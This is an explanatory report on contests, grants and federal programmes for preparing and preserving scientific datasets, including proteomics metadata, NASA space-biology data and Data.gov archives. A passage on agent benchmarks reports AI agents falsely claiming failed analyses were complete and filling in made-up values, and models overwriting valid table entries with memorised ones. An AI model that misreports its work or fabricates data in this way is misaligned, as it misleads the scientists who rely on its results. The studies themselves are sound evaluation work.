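In the Virtual Cell Challenge and the contests before it, contestants made predictions from prepared data. Two newer contests are closer to ProtoStar's stated purpose because they are meant to get more use out of data that is already public. In one, contestants had to write missing descriptions for protein datasets. In the other, NASA plans to pay for scientific findings from biology experiments in space.

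### Writing the missing metadata for protein data

The National Synthesis Center for Emergence in the Molecular and Cellular Sciences (NCEMS) is a research centre at Penn State University that looks for new biology in existing data. One of its working groups built a tool that uses language models to read papers and AI agents to tidy proteomics records, according to Penn State's *Four researchers win data harmonization competition* (2026). The centre also gave the same problem to outsiders through Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests.

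Researchers submitted more than 12,000 projects to the ProteomeXchange repositories in 2024, and *PaxDb v6.0* reports that most projects lack a standard file linking the samples to the data. If a curator needed two hours to write each file, covering all the 2024 projects would take about 14 people a year of full-time work.

The standard file uses the Sample and Data Relationship Format (SDRF), which proteomics researchers introduced in 2021. It is a table with one row for each data file from the instrument. The sample rows in the organisers' instructions, bigbio's *Harmonizing the Data of Your Data*, look roughly like this:

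| Raw data file | Organism | Disease | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ad_pl01.raw | Homo sapiens | cancer | control |
| ad_pl02.raw | Homo sapiens | cancer | treated |

The last column matters most to anyone comparing treated with untreated patients, and nobody could guess its contents from the file names. A real table has many more columns, which cover the sample, the instrument settings and whatever the researchers deliberately varied. Many values must also be standard terms. "Blood serum", for example, becomes "NT=blood serum;AC=UBERON:0001977", where the second part is its number in a catalogue of anatomy. The format's specification, HUPO Proteomics Standards Initiative's *Sample and Data Relationship Format for Proteomics (SDRF-Proteomics)* (2026), is more than 2,600 lines long, which may partly explain why so few laboratories write these files by hand.

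Contestants received the full text of a set of papers together with the correct tables, and could use them to develop any method, from hand-written rules to a language model. They then produced tables for a second set of papers without seeing the correct tables.

Some reuses of proteomics data don't require complete metadata. *Unlocking the Next Decade of Proteomics with Standardized, Structured Metadata* lists several widely used tools whose makers trained them on public datasets with incomplete metadata. One of them, DeepLC, predicts how long a protein fragment takes to pass through a separating column, which doesn't require knowing whether the patient was ill.

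### What the score rewarded

The organisers scored each column of each dataset with F1, the same combination of precision and recall as in the flood contest, and averaged the results. For example, if a study compares Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, the disease column should contain two values, "Alzheimer's disease" and "normal". An entry with "Alzheimer's disease" in every row has a precision of 100% but a recall of 50%, because it includes only one of the two values. Its F1 score for that column is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the entry also has the right organism (1.0) and leaves the instrument blank (0), its average over the three columns is 0.56.

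This average gives a rarely used column as much weight as the disease column. It also gives contestants a reason to attempt the difficult columns, since a method that fills in only the species can't score well.

But according to one contestant's write-up, also called *Harmonizing the Data of Your Data*, the scoring program compared the set of distinct values in each column, not the individual rows. An entry could therefore label every patient as healthy and every healthy person as a patient, and still get full marks for the disease column. Those labels would mislead researchers who reuse the data, which is worse than giving them no labels.

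The program also treats similarly spelled values as the same answer, with a default threshold of 80% similarity. This is a sensible way to allow for small differences in wording, but by the usual formula "treated" and "untreated" are 87.5% alike (twice the seven shared letters, divided by the 16 letters in both words), so the program could accept one in place of the other. Checking each file's group separately, and requiring an exact match for that column, would fix both problems.

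### How the contestants did

Penn State reports that 717 people entered and 250 teams took part, making more than 5,000 submissions. Only just over 20 were complete, perhaps because the organisers wanted working code as well as the answers. Jason Karpeles, a data scientist at the company PMG, won the first prize of $5,000. Juan Gil and Kimberly Duran of Prometio Group shared $3,000 for second place, and Rohan Vinaik of StemCellerant received $1,000 for third.

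The announcement doesn't describe the winners' methods or give their scores. The organisers' instructions include a score of 0.91, but only as an example of the scoring program's output. Ian Sitarik, one of the organisers, called the competition very successful and said that the variety of approaches would help NCEMS build a better resource. He may well be right, but without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the best program is good enough to run on thousands of undocumented datasets.

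The contestant who explained the scoring reported a score of 0.276, which ranked 89th of 250 teams with 22 days to go. Even a method in the upper half of the table was, at that point, getting most of the metadata wrong or leaving it out.

The contestant's best program used sources in order of trust. It started with the organisers' own answers where a dataset also appeared in the training set, then used the repository's records, simple text patterns in the paper, and finally the names of the data files. Five of the test datasets had no paper text, so the file names were sometimes the only clue. If one value appeared in more than 80% of a dataset's files, the program could copy it to the rest.

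An earlier version used PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, and did worse. The model kept replacing correct values from the repository with confident wrong guesses. PubMedBERT is much older and smaller than today's leading models, so this result is weak evidence of what they could do. Even with a stronger model, it is still a good idea to trust repository values over the model's inferences, because a value that a depositor entered is usually better evidence than one a model inferred from prose.

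Another of the contestant's examples is slightly worrying because "blood serum" and "EDTA plasma" apparently both had to be converted to the standard term for serum. Plasma still contains clotting proteins that serum has mostly lost, which matters in a study of proteins. Either the contestant misunderstood the answers, or the answers failed to distinguish plasma from serum and a program that distinguished them would have lost points.

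### NASA's Data to Discovery challenge

NASA's contest starts where the NCEMS contest ends, with data that already uses common vocabularies and metadata formats. Contestants should therefore be able to compare studies without first working out what the columns mean. The data comes from the Open Science Data Repository, which holds results from experiments on mice, fruit flies, plants and microbes in space and in simulated space conditions. NASA also lists human data, tissue chips (small devices that hold living tissue), images and records of the conditions on board.

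DrivenData's *Data to Discovery* describes two tracks, and teams may enter both. In the astronaut health track, teams identify biological warning signs, build predictive models or find targets for treatments that would protect people in space. In the other, they look for ways to make crops on long missions more reliable, nutritious or productive. The prize pool is $380,000, about 42 times what NCEMS paid its winners.

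The challenge has three stages, with prizes at each:

- **Proposal (November 2026 to February 2027).** Teams describe their question, the data they will use and their planned approach.
- **Analysis (April to July 2027).** Selected teams carry out their plans and submit preliminary results.
- **Publication (August to December 2027).** The top teams refine their work, make sure that others can reproduce it and prepare manuscripts for open-access journals.

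Only US citizens and permanent residents, and teams that they lead, can win cash. A laboratory in Europe or Japan would therefore need a US citizen or permanent resident to lead its team to be eligible for a cash prize. The official rules will set out the other eligibility conditions.

In late November 2026, DrivenData had not opened the challenge and was collecting email addresses from people who wanted to know when it would. The launch was planned for December, although the timetable had the proposal stage starting in November, so teams may have less time than scheduled to write their proposals.

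### Paying for a finding or paying for a score

NCEMS could grade more than 5,000 submissions with one program and give contestants their scores immediately. Its $9,000 in prizes was enough to attract 250 teams. NASA, by contrast, will need people to read the proposals, judge the preliminary results and decide which manuscripts to support, so it has to select teams early. The winners will also have to work for about a year.

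The US National Institutes of Health used a similar design in 2024 for a prize that rewarded research using data from general repositories such as Dryad and Zenodo. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, lists $25,000 for each of up to ten plans in the first phase and a grand prize of $100,000 in the second. The prizes total $500,000, so up to half of the money could go to teams before they had found anything. This is a sensible way to share the risk, because a team can do everything right and still discover that the data doesn't contain an answer.

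Contests that reward findings have their own weaknesses. Journal editors may prefer a surprising result to a careful study that doesn't find one, and surprising results are easy to get by accident. Suppose a team compares the activity of 10,000 genes in mice that went to space and mice that stayed on the ground. Even if spaceflight had no effect, a test with the usual 5% false positive rate would flag about 500 genes. Statisticians can correct for this only if they know how many comparisons the team made.

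NASA's proposal stage should help, since each team has to state its question first. But the data is public, so a team could still look for a promising pattern before writing its proposal. Reviewers could ask the team to confirm the pattern in a dataset that wasn't used to find it. The repository's common formats make this check easier.

NASA's design is attractive for an effort like ProtoStar mainly because it tests whether outsiders can use the data. NASA would learn more from the contest if it asked every team, including those that win nothing, which datasets they rejected and why.

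A third option is to reward the preparation itself. NIDDK, an NIH institute that studies diabetes, did this in its now-completed *Data Centric Challenge*. The winning teams' scripts for producing AI-ready data are public, but anyone who wants the underlying study data has to request it. A researcher with permission can therefore repeat the work. Someone else can also take over more easily from a script than from a cleaned file alone, because they can correct one step and run the rest again.

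### Whether AI agents make the preparation unnecessary

AI agents may eventually do most of this work, from filling in the metadata to running the analysis. Several teams tested agents on parts of it in 2026.

The simplest part is finding facts that somebody wrote down. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on more than 9,000 experiments that human curators had already labelled. The model had to find the mouse strain or cell line in the text and match it to a standard term. It labelled 77% of the mouse experiments and 59% of the cell line experiments correctly, and it also exposed mistakes by the curators. Newer models would probably do better. At 59%, though, 410 of every 1,000 experiments would lack a correct label, and a user wouldn't know which ones.

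Cleaning is harder to judge because a model may have memorized the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, used a standard test table of films in which some entries give a range of years instead of a single release year. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year 91% of the time. The researchers then replaced the names in the table with invented ones and left the year ranges unchanged. Accuracy fell to 18% for names made of English words and 13% for names made of random syllables.

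The ranges still contained enough information for a good answer, since taking the middle year would have been right for 167 of the 190 films (88%). The model evidently relied on recognising the film instead of working out the pattern in the table. This is a problem for scientific data, because new river readings or patient samples are much more like the invented films than the famous ones.

Yang and colleagues also found that models sometimes "correct" things that are not wrong. They gave well-known films different directors and asked commercial models to clean the table. With the standard instructions, the models changed 68% to 100% of these entries back to the real director. When explicitly told to go by the table, they changed 0% to 40%, depending on the model. A scientist would worry that an agent might similarly replace a surprising laboratory measurement with the expected value.

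These tests gave the models less information than they would have in ordinary use. The models saw only 20 rows at a time, and the researchers chose the rows so that the answer never appeared in another record of the same hospital or brewery. Programs that could work on the whole table kept high scores on the hospital and beer data even after the names changed, because they could use repeated records and regular formatting. An agent that writes a cleaning program for the full dataset may therefore do much better than a model that edits one cell at a time.

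Full scientific analyses give agents more chances to go wrong. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could redo 20 published biology studies from the raw data. Each agent received the research question and the methods, including the software and its settings, and had to reproduce tables from the original study. The best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the 138 tables closely enough to preserve their biological meaning.

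Models scored much lower on studies with more data. Across all the models, the average score was 0.37 for studies with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 for those with more than 100. Models also had trouble with long chains of analysis, although the pattern was uneven. They passed 30% of the tables that came directly from raw data, 44% of those one step further on and 24% of the rest. In some of the worst attempts, the models stopped early, kept repeating a failing step or filled in made-up values.

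An attempt cost $43 and took 6.8 hours on average. At that price, an agent that gets half of the tables right is already useful to a laboratory that can check them. Koch and colleagues point out that many of the steps are comparable to whole tasks that challenged models a year earlier, and the scores will probably keep rising. But the researchers had chosen the studies, gathered the raw data and written out the methods, so the test measures what agents can do after people have done much of the preparation.

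Tests on microscope images gave similar results. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 16 analyses from published studies and ran each agent three times on each. The best average score was 0.65 out of 1. Agents did well at counting cells and outlining them in flat images, but in the main comparison no agent scored above 0.05 at measuring small spots inside cells in three dimensions. More detailed instructions from an expert barely changed the average, but with one model they raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42.

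An agent's results often varied between attempts at the same task. In 40% of the agent and task pairings in the main comparison, the best and worst scores from three runs differed by more than 0.2. Most agents also failed to detect their own errors. Pan and colleagues found that 32 of the 36 runs that delivered the required files but scored below 0.1 ended with a claim that the work was complete. These counts exclude two agents whose closing message is an automatic summary.

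A careful reader can't necessarily spot the bad runs either. An expert cell biologist graded the methods in 20 runs without seeing how accurate the results were, and the grades had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) faces the same difficulty with tables. It compares seven ways of cleaning medical, financial and radiation data, but on the original files it can only describe what each one did, because nobody has a trusted clean version for comparison. A sudden spike in a radiation record may come from a broken sensor or a real leak.

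Agents can already do much of the converting, searching and programming, so a group of universities would be foolish to pay people to do all of it by hand. People are still needed to prepare a carefully checked sample. If curators prepare 50 datasets and an agent then prepares the same 50 without seeing their answers, the organisers will know roughly how often the agent is wrong before they use it on 5,000.

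Even that sample can mislead if it contains errors. One table that Yang and colleagues examined lists biomedical articles, and a spreadsheet had garbled some of its supposedly correct answers. Outside the rows used in development, 94% of a cleaning program's credited repairs (434 of 461) only reproduced the way the answer file converted dates. A repair that matched the article's real entry in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, received no credit.

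### What a model can recover and what nobody wrote down

Yang and colleagues sort the errors in a table into three groups: those that a rule can reverse, those where the remaining data narrows down the correct value, and those where the data doesn't determine that value. Metadata for a proteomics study can contain much the same kinds of errors.

| Missing detail | Where an agent might find it | Main difficulty |
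|---|---|---|
| Model of the instrument | The raw data file | Little, since a program can copy it |
| Species | Protein fragments in the measurements | Related species share many fragments |
| Each patient's disease | The paper or its supplementary files | Names there may not match the data files |
| Whether a patient had eaten before giving blood | Only in the researchers' own notes, if anywhere | The agent may fill in a likely answer |

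*The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies* reports that repositories contained 62% of important sample details, and that repositories and papers together contained 74.8%. These figures suggest that an agent that read every paper perfectly would recover about a third of the details missing from the repositories. Better models can't extract the remaining 25.2% from either source, though they may be able to infer some of it from the measurements.

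Some of the missing quarter can still be recovered. Researchers may have recorded a patient's age but left it out of both the paper and the repository, perhaps for privacy or because no form had a field for it. A university can ask its staff while they still work there and can find their notes. That gets harder every year, so it makes sense to start with datasets whose creators are about to retire or change jobs, and to convert the files later.

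When an agent fills in a detail, users need to know that it came from an agent. "Female" could come from a doctor's record, a line in a paper or a guess based on the patient's proteins, and all three will look equally reliable in the same column. *Omics data discovery agents* describes a system that used GPT-5 to extract information from 4,210 articles and stored the model's exact version, its provider and the time with every extraction. If the model later turns out to confuse plasma with serum, users can find the affected entries and redo the extractions. A repository could also store the sentence from the paper that supports each value, and leave the cell empty where there isn't one.

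## Federal funding for AI-ready datasets

Universities can also apply for grants to prepare old data. A grant pays a team in advance for work it has proposed, whereas a contest usually pays only the best teams, after they have done the work. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a grant programme for a problem much like the one Carnegie Mellon describes, with a budget at least 150 times NASA's prize pool.

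### The National Science Foundation's dataset programme

NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* (NSF 26-512, 2026) is the programme's call for proposals. Teams can use the money to combine existing datasets, use AI to help write missing metadata, or build software that feeds the data to AI tools. They can't use it to collect new datasets, so the programme can't do much about a shortage of measurements like the one in RNA research.

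| Type of award | Maximum per award | Expected number | Cost if every award is at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | $200,000 | 10 to 20 | $2 million to $4 million |
| Impact | $2 million | 10 to 20 | $20 million to $40 million |
| Flagship | $5 million | 5 to 10 | $25 million to $50 million |

NSF expects to spend between $60 million and $100 million, depending on its budget. The $100 million it advertises is the top of that range, and even 50 awards of the maximum size would cost only $94 million. The call doesn't make clear whether this money is for the first round alone or also for later ones.

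The publicity is also misleading about the size of the grants. NSF's news item gives a range of $2 million to $5 million for awards other than planning grants, but in the call these figures are the maximums for two types of award. A team that needs only $600,000 can apply for an Impact award.

Impact and Flagship awards last up to three years. Planning grants pay for meetings and early exploration, which would suit a field like microbiome research, where people still have to agree on what to record about each sample. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, and NSF lists the next deadline as November 3, 2027. As of early December 2026, the programme has no results to judge.

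### What applicants must promise

Applicants must name the scientific questions the improved data would help answer and the people who would use it. They must explain who will control access, how outsiders can contribute, how the team will protect the data from tampering, and how it will decide when to retire the dataset. They also need a way to measure use and a plan for maintenance. At least three outside experts review most proposals.

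Asking for a named scientific question is sensible, because whether a dataset is ready for AI depends on how it will be used. NSF also suggests that projects might correct noise and fill gaps. Teams that do this should keep the original data for scientists who need to see the gaps.

The programme's measures of success are less demanding than its requirements for applicants. They include datasets "expanded or established", students trained in using AI on scientific data, and use of research facilities. A project could therefore count as a success by enlarging a dataset and training two students, even if no outsider opened the files. NSF would learn more by publishing the usage figures that each team already has to collect.

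Reviewers also have to consider how novel the proposed improvements are, which may put dull but useful work at a disadvantage. The microbiome audit found 539 studies with usable DNA sequences but no disease status, age or sex attached. If a curator needed two days per study to read the article, write to the researchers and correct the record, the work would take 1,078 working days, or nearly five years for one person. At $120,000 a year, including benefits, it would cost about $560,000, well under the limit for an Impact award.

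Writing to 539 research teams isn't novel, though. An applicant would probably have to present the job as a test of a new AI method, and might then spend much of the grant on the method. Some of that work would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't recover facts that only the original researchers have.

### Systems for storing and moving the data

Even a well-prepared dataset is hard to use if it is too large to move. On July 22, 2026, the day after posting the dataset call, NSF announced $83 million in awards through another programme, Integrated Data Systems and Services (IDSS). The awards fund national systems that store, share and analyse data, and connect it to computers and AI models.

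The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin leads one of the projects, Fabric for AI-Driven Science (FabAID). According to CHTC's *NSF announces $83M investment in integrated data systems and services* (2026), FabAID will build a "national data fabric" that connects repositories with computing resources. These resources include the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which NSF gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models.

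Suppose an ecologist has 50 terabytes of forest photographs in one university's repository and computing time at a centre in another state. Copying all the photographs at one gigabit per second would take more than four and a half days. With a good data fabric, the ecologist's program could fetch the photographs it needs from wherever they are stored. FabAID is also meant to make large datasets easier to curate, but someone will still have to identify the tree species in each photograph.

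### What the AI Action Plan asks for

Both NSF programmes follow from the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which set the goal of creating the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets. The White House wanted a government committee to recommend minimum quality standards for the data scientists use to train models. It also proposed secure computing systems for restricted federal data and a possible programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land.

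The most promising proposals concern incentives. Agencies would consider the impact of a researcher's earlier datasets when awarding new grants, which would help address the problem, raised by Channing and Ghosh, that universities give little credit for data. Federally funded researchers would also have to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their work, except proprietary or sensitive ones.

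The clearest progress so far is in funding. NSF published *Integrated Data Systems & Services (IDSS)* (2025), the first call for those awards, about two weeks after the plan. When NSF announced the programme's launch, it also named ten datasets it would add to the NAIRR pilot.

NSF has been slower to reward researchers who share data. It mentions this aim in the 2026 dataset call, but none of the call's additional review criteria gives applicants credit for datasets they have already released. Reviewers may still consider such datasets under the general criteria. NSF could easily have added a specific criterion, and thousands of researchers would then have known that a good dataset might help them win their next grant.

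New money for datasets may also come at the expense of other research. Zhang (2025) reports in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* that the administration's budget request at the time would have added AI funding in many of NSF's research directorates while cutting the same directorates by 40% to 75%. This was only a request, and Congress sets the budget. But if an agency pays for far fewer new measurements, it will eventually have less data to prepare for AI.

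### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is much larger than either NSF programme. It is meant to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a single platform that combines federal datasets with supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories.

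The department had 120 days, until March 2026, to choose a first set of data and models and work on their format, metadata and origin. By then it also had to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. It had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one national problem.

In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In February 2026, it published a list of 26 scientific problems for the Genesis Mission to work on. By July, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The first year's projects numbered 297 by October (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*).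 None of these figures measures how many federal datasets an outside scientist can now find and use.

One of the October awards is relevant to the shortage of RNA data. A team led by the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others can train AI models on it. The announcement doesn't specify whether the team will measure the new structures in the laboratory or calculate them. This matters because a model trained on calculated structures may learn the mistakes of the program that produced them. Most of the other 11 large awards are for models, simulations and design tools. The 12 awards total $159 million, an average of about $13 million, which is more than two and a half times what NSF will pay for a Flagship project.

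Before the first awards for these problems, IFP, a think tank that generally supports the mission, argued that 26 priorities were too many. It also asked the department to clarify whether the platform is mainly for general scientific use or for solving the listed problems. The answer affects how people should prepare the data, because a fusion team can work with data that close colleagues prepared for fusion research, but a general platform needs documentation that people unfamiliar with the data can follow.

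The platform may also be less open than a public repository. The executive order requires the department to vet outside users and strictly control their access. This is reasonable for data with military uses, but if the department applies the same checks to harmless climate data, many students and foreign scientists won't use it.

Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Congress needs to provide more money for science and pass a law to make the mission permanent. In November, he rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

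### Whether ProtoStar is connected to these programmes

The notice from CMU Libraries doesn't connect the ProtoStar Challenge to the NSF dataset programme, IDSS or the Genesis Mission. It mentions "federal partners" but doesn't name them. The launch came six days before NSF's deadline, but that could easily be a coincidence, since many organisations announced AI and science projects in 2026.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Lead Three DOE Genesis Mission Awards* describes one Genesis Mission project that will create shared tools for working with huge astronomical datasets stored in different places. The project sounds similar to ProtoStar, but that doesn't establish a connection, because a large university runs many unrelated projects. Hugging Face's advice to the Department of Energy doesn't establish one either, because the department had asked the public for comments.

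### What grants and contests pay for

A contest works best when one excellent answer is enough. If 250 teams try to predict protein structures and one succeeds, everybody can use the winning method. The sponsor doesn't have to guess in advance who will find it, which is an advantage over a grant, where reviewers have to choose from proposals.

Most of the work of preparing data is specific to each dataset. Suppose 50 university teams each repair a different dataset and the sponsor gives prizes to the best three. The other 47 datasets may be just as useful to the scientists who need them, but their teams get nothing and may not finish the job. A sponsor who wants all 50 datasets should fund them all, through either grants or a fixed payment for each dataset that passes an inspection.

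Fixed payments would also avoid the main weakness of grants, that the funder pays for effort. An NSF team can spend three years and $2 million on a dataset that turns out to be badly documented. NSF may notice the trouble in the yearly reports it requires, but by then it has paid for much of the work. If the sponsor inspected the dataset before paying, it would owe nothing for a bad one. However, the team would need enough money to reach the inspection, which favours rich universities.

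Contests can also draw attention to datasets. CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission* found that several earlier government contests asked people to build scientific AI from federal datasets. Some organisers also hoped that contestants would become familiar with the datasets and use them again. NSF asks its grant teams for an outreach plan, but a contest's deadline and prize attract people more strongly than a plan does.

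Sponsors can combine grants and prizes, and the Genesis order allows for both. A grant could pay the people who know a dataset to prepare it, and a contest could then invite outsiders to use it, much as in the foundation's own machine learning contests.

### Who pays for failed attempts

A contest pays only the winners, so nearly all of the 250 teams in the proteomics metadata contest earned nothing. If each team spent 40 hours on it, they worked 10,000 hours in total for $9,000 in prizes, or 90 cents an hour. Students may enjoy this and learn from it, but a professional curator can't often work for free.

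Grant funders bear the financial risk that a project fails, but applicants lose the time they spend on rejected proposals. Gil told Axios in June that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals for Genesis, a department record. If 297 led to projects, the success rate was about 6%. If each of the roughly 4,700 unsuccessful proposals took three weeks of one person's time, together they would have taken about 300 years of work, mostly from people employed to do research at universities and laboratories.

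A losing contest entry leaves behind some code or a partly cleaned dataset that the organisers could publish, whereas a rejected proposal is usually of little use to anyone except its authors, who may send an improved version elsewhere. NSF's planning grants can reduce this wasted effort a little by letting a team test its idea before writing a proposal for $5 million.

The two arrangements also exclude different people. Many contests are open to anyone with a laptop and some free time, while NSF accepts dataset proposals only from organisations such as universities, companies and state governments. A retired hydrologist who knows where all the river sensors were could enter a contest but could seek the grant only through an institution.

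### Who looks after the data afterwards

NSF is right to require a maintenance plan, which contest organisers often don't. But the grant pays for at most three years, although the data may be useful for thirty. A Flagship award spread over three years comes to about $1.7 million a year, roughly a sixth of what the Protein Data Bank seems to receive. The team could apply again in a later round, but it would have to convince reviewers that correcting errors and answering users' questions is novel.

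ExecutiveGov reports that NSF may renew its larger IDSS infrastructure awards if money is available and the project has done well. The dataset call has no similar provision, so a university may find it easier to get continuing support for the system that stores a dataset than for the person who understands the data.

NSF warns applicants that dataset awards may include "termination for convenience" clauses, which let the government end a grant early for its own reasons. If that happened, a university that had hired two curators for three years would have to pay them itself or let them go before the work was finished.

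Contest winners usually have no duty to maintain anything after they receive their prize, so whoever hosts the data has to maintain it. Grant teams have promised to do this work, but NSF can do little to enforce that promise after the last payment. It can reject a team's next proposal, but that won't repair the dataset.

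## Keeping public research data available

An unmaintained dataset can still be repaired later if its host keeps it online, but not every host does. Over the winter of 2024–25, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab copied the datasets listed on Data.gov, the US government's open data catalogue, so that people could still get them if the originals disappeared.

### Harvard's copy of Data.gov

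Agencies keep much of their data on their own websites, and Data.gov only links to it, so the catalogue can't restore a file that an agency removes. According to the Library Innovation Lab's *Public Data Project*, the copying ran from November 2024 to January 2025, starting before the change of administration. Harvard Law School compares the archive to the library's 39 early manuscript copies of Magna Carta. The archive is meant to let anyone use the data, whatever happens to the original.

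Library Innovation Lab (2025) released the archive on February 6, 2025, along with the software used to build it, so that others can build similar collections. The archive contains more than 311,000 datasets, on subjects from car recalls to chronic disease. For each dataset, the lab stored the catalogue's description as well as the data.

The lab packed every entry in BagIt, a Library of Congress standard for transferring digital files. A BagIt package is a folder containing the data and a list of checksums, one for each file, which reveal accidental changes. A forger could change both a file and its checksum, so the lab also adds a digital signature made with a secret key that only the lab holds. Anyone can check the signature, but a forger can't produce a valid one without the key. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the lab collected, though the agency's numbers could still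 be wrong.

The packages are on Source Cooperative, a data-sharing platform from the non-profit organisation Radiant Earth. In October 2025 the Library Innovation Lab added a search page that runs in the user's web browser, so the lab doesn't need to pay for a database server. Each result links to the archived copy and, if it still exists, the original.

The Library Innovation Lab originally planned to add new datasets to its Data.gov archive every day, but the archive has apparently grown little. *Data.gov Archive Search* lists 311,604 datasets, and the first announcement gave a figure of over 311,000. The stated size rose from 16 to 17.9 terabytes, but this may only be a change of units, since 17.9 trillion bytes is about 16.3 terabytes in the binary units that many computers use. The archive is probably best treated as a snapshot of Data.gov from one winter.

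### What has happened to federal data since 2025

News reports have often said that the Trump administration removed 3,000 datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* traces this figure to Data.gov's counter, which fell by about 3,000 in the administration's first weeks. The counter is a poor guide to how many datasets were removed. In early spring 2025 the Harvard lab saw it rise by 6,000 one month and fall by 2,000 the next, and the lab notes that such swings occur naturally when agencies reorganise their websites. A single survey can also appear as hundreds of entries, because the catalogue may list each of the survey's files separately.

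The federation, a non-profit science policy group, keeps a stricter count. The count includes a data product if the government has stopped collecting it, or has stopped publishing results that outsiders couldn't easily reproduce. Each case needs primary evidence, such as an agency's notice. By July 2026 the federation had counted 28 products. Hundreds of other datasets continued but had lost variables, most commonly gender identity, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity.

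Denice Ross, who leads the federation's work on data policy, was US chief data scientist under President Biden, according to FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach* (2026), so she is not a neutral observer. But her group's count is far lower than the popular one, and the group publishes its reasoning. Newsday quotes data scientists as saying that the government had completely ended dozens of datasets out of the hundreds of thousands it produces.

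Agencies have given reasons for some of these decisions:

- **Food security.** The Department of Agriculture ended a survey of whether households have enough to eat, which it called "redundant".
- **Mink farming.** The department's statistics service said its Mink Survey was no longer necessary, and the industry had indeed been shrinking for years. The federation would have kept the survey because COVID had spread between mink and people on farms.
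- **City economies.** The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped publishing economic output and personal income for metropolitan areas, partly to protect privacy. If it publishes a metropolitan total and the figures for all but one of the counties, anyone can work out the missing county by subtraction. The bureau therefore had to withhold more county figures.

The federation accepts the bureau's decision as routine, since the county data continues and users can add it up themselves. Agencies also took down data to comply with the president's first-day executive orders but later restored most of it, and the federation leaves out the restored data too.

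Other changes came without an explanation. A survey of violence against children and young people stopped without formal notice after it had finished its pilot and lost its staff to job cuts. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight. Nobody had archived the earlier version of the report, so researchers can't compare it with the new one to see how the bureau reclassified people.

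Agencies often don't have to warn users before cutting data. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, they must tell the public before they make substantive changes to a survey or form, but usually not before they end one. For data from satellites and other sensors, they typically have no duty to give notice. The Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* describes most of the cuts as probably legal under the act.

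Several groups now watch for changes. dataindex.us, the team behind the federation's count, follows the requests that agencies must file when they create, renew or modify a collection, according to MIT Libraries' *Overview for USA federal data*. The Data Rescue Project had preserved more than 1,000 datasets by October 2025, most of them in an archive at the University of Michigan. A team that handles 1,000 datasets can check each one more closely than a team that copies 311,000, but it has to guess which ones people will need.

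### What a copy can't replace

A copy of a dataset doesn't include anything added after the day it was made. This hardly matters for a finished experiment, but a copy of a continuing survey gets less useful each year. A court ordered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to restore its Social Vulnerability Index, which shows which communities would have the most trouble coping with a disaster. The agency no longer updates the index, so planners who use it will gradually be relying on outdated information.

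Keeping copies of data also doesn't replace the work federal staff did to combine it. PRAMS, a survey of new mothers, continues, but the CDC no longer publishes it nationally or supplies standardised national weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to answer than others. Without these weights, researchers can't simply pool the states' files and treat the result as nationally representative.

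Outsiders can sometimes continue a dataset that an agency has dropped if they hire the person who ran it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) ended its record of weather and climate disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. Climate Central, a non-profit organisation, hired the NOAA researcher behind the record and rebuilt the model. No one could do this for the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, because the misconduct records it drew on are inside federal agencies.

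Even data that outsiders can collect may lose some of its value if the government stops collecting it. Until 2025, many US embassies measured air pollution and published the results. Residents can buy their own sensors, but the embassies' figures provided an independent check on what local officials reported. The federation cites research that found the embassies' monitoring led to substantial reductions in fine particles.

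The Data Rescue Project points to the loss of analysis tools such as EJScreen, which mapped pollution alongside information about nearby residents. Removing the tool left the data in place but made it harder to use and interpret. Staff cuts gradually have a similar effect, because the remaining employees have less time to write metadata and prepare data for sharing. Ross told FedScoop that this lost capacity may be the hardest to recover.

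### Why repositories close

Research repositories also close for reasons unrelated to national politics. *Disappearing repositories* (Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) found that 191 of the 3,069 research data repositories in a registry (6.2%) had shut down. The true share is probably higher, because the registry started in 2012 and will have missed many earlier closures. More than half of the closures happened from 2018 onwards, according to *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (Gibson and Thaney, 2026).

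The closed repositories had a median age of 12 years. This figure leaves out repositories that are still running, including some social science archives from the 1960s, so it isn't the typical lifespan of a repository. Still, a university that wants to keep data for 30 years should expect that it may have to move the data to another repository at least once.

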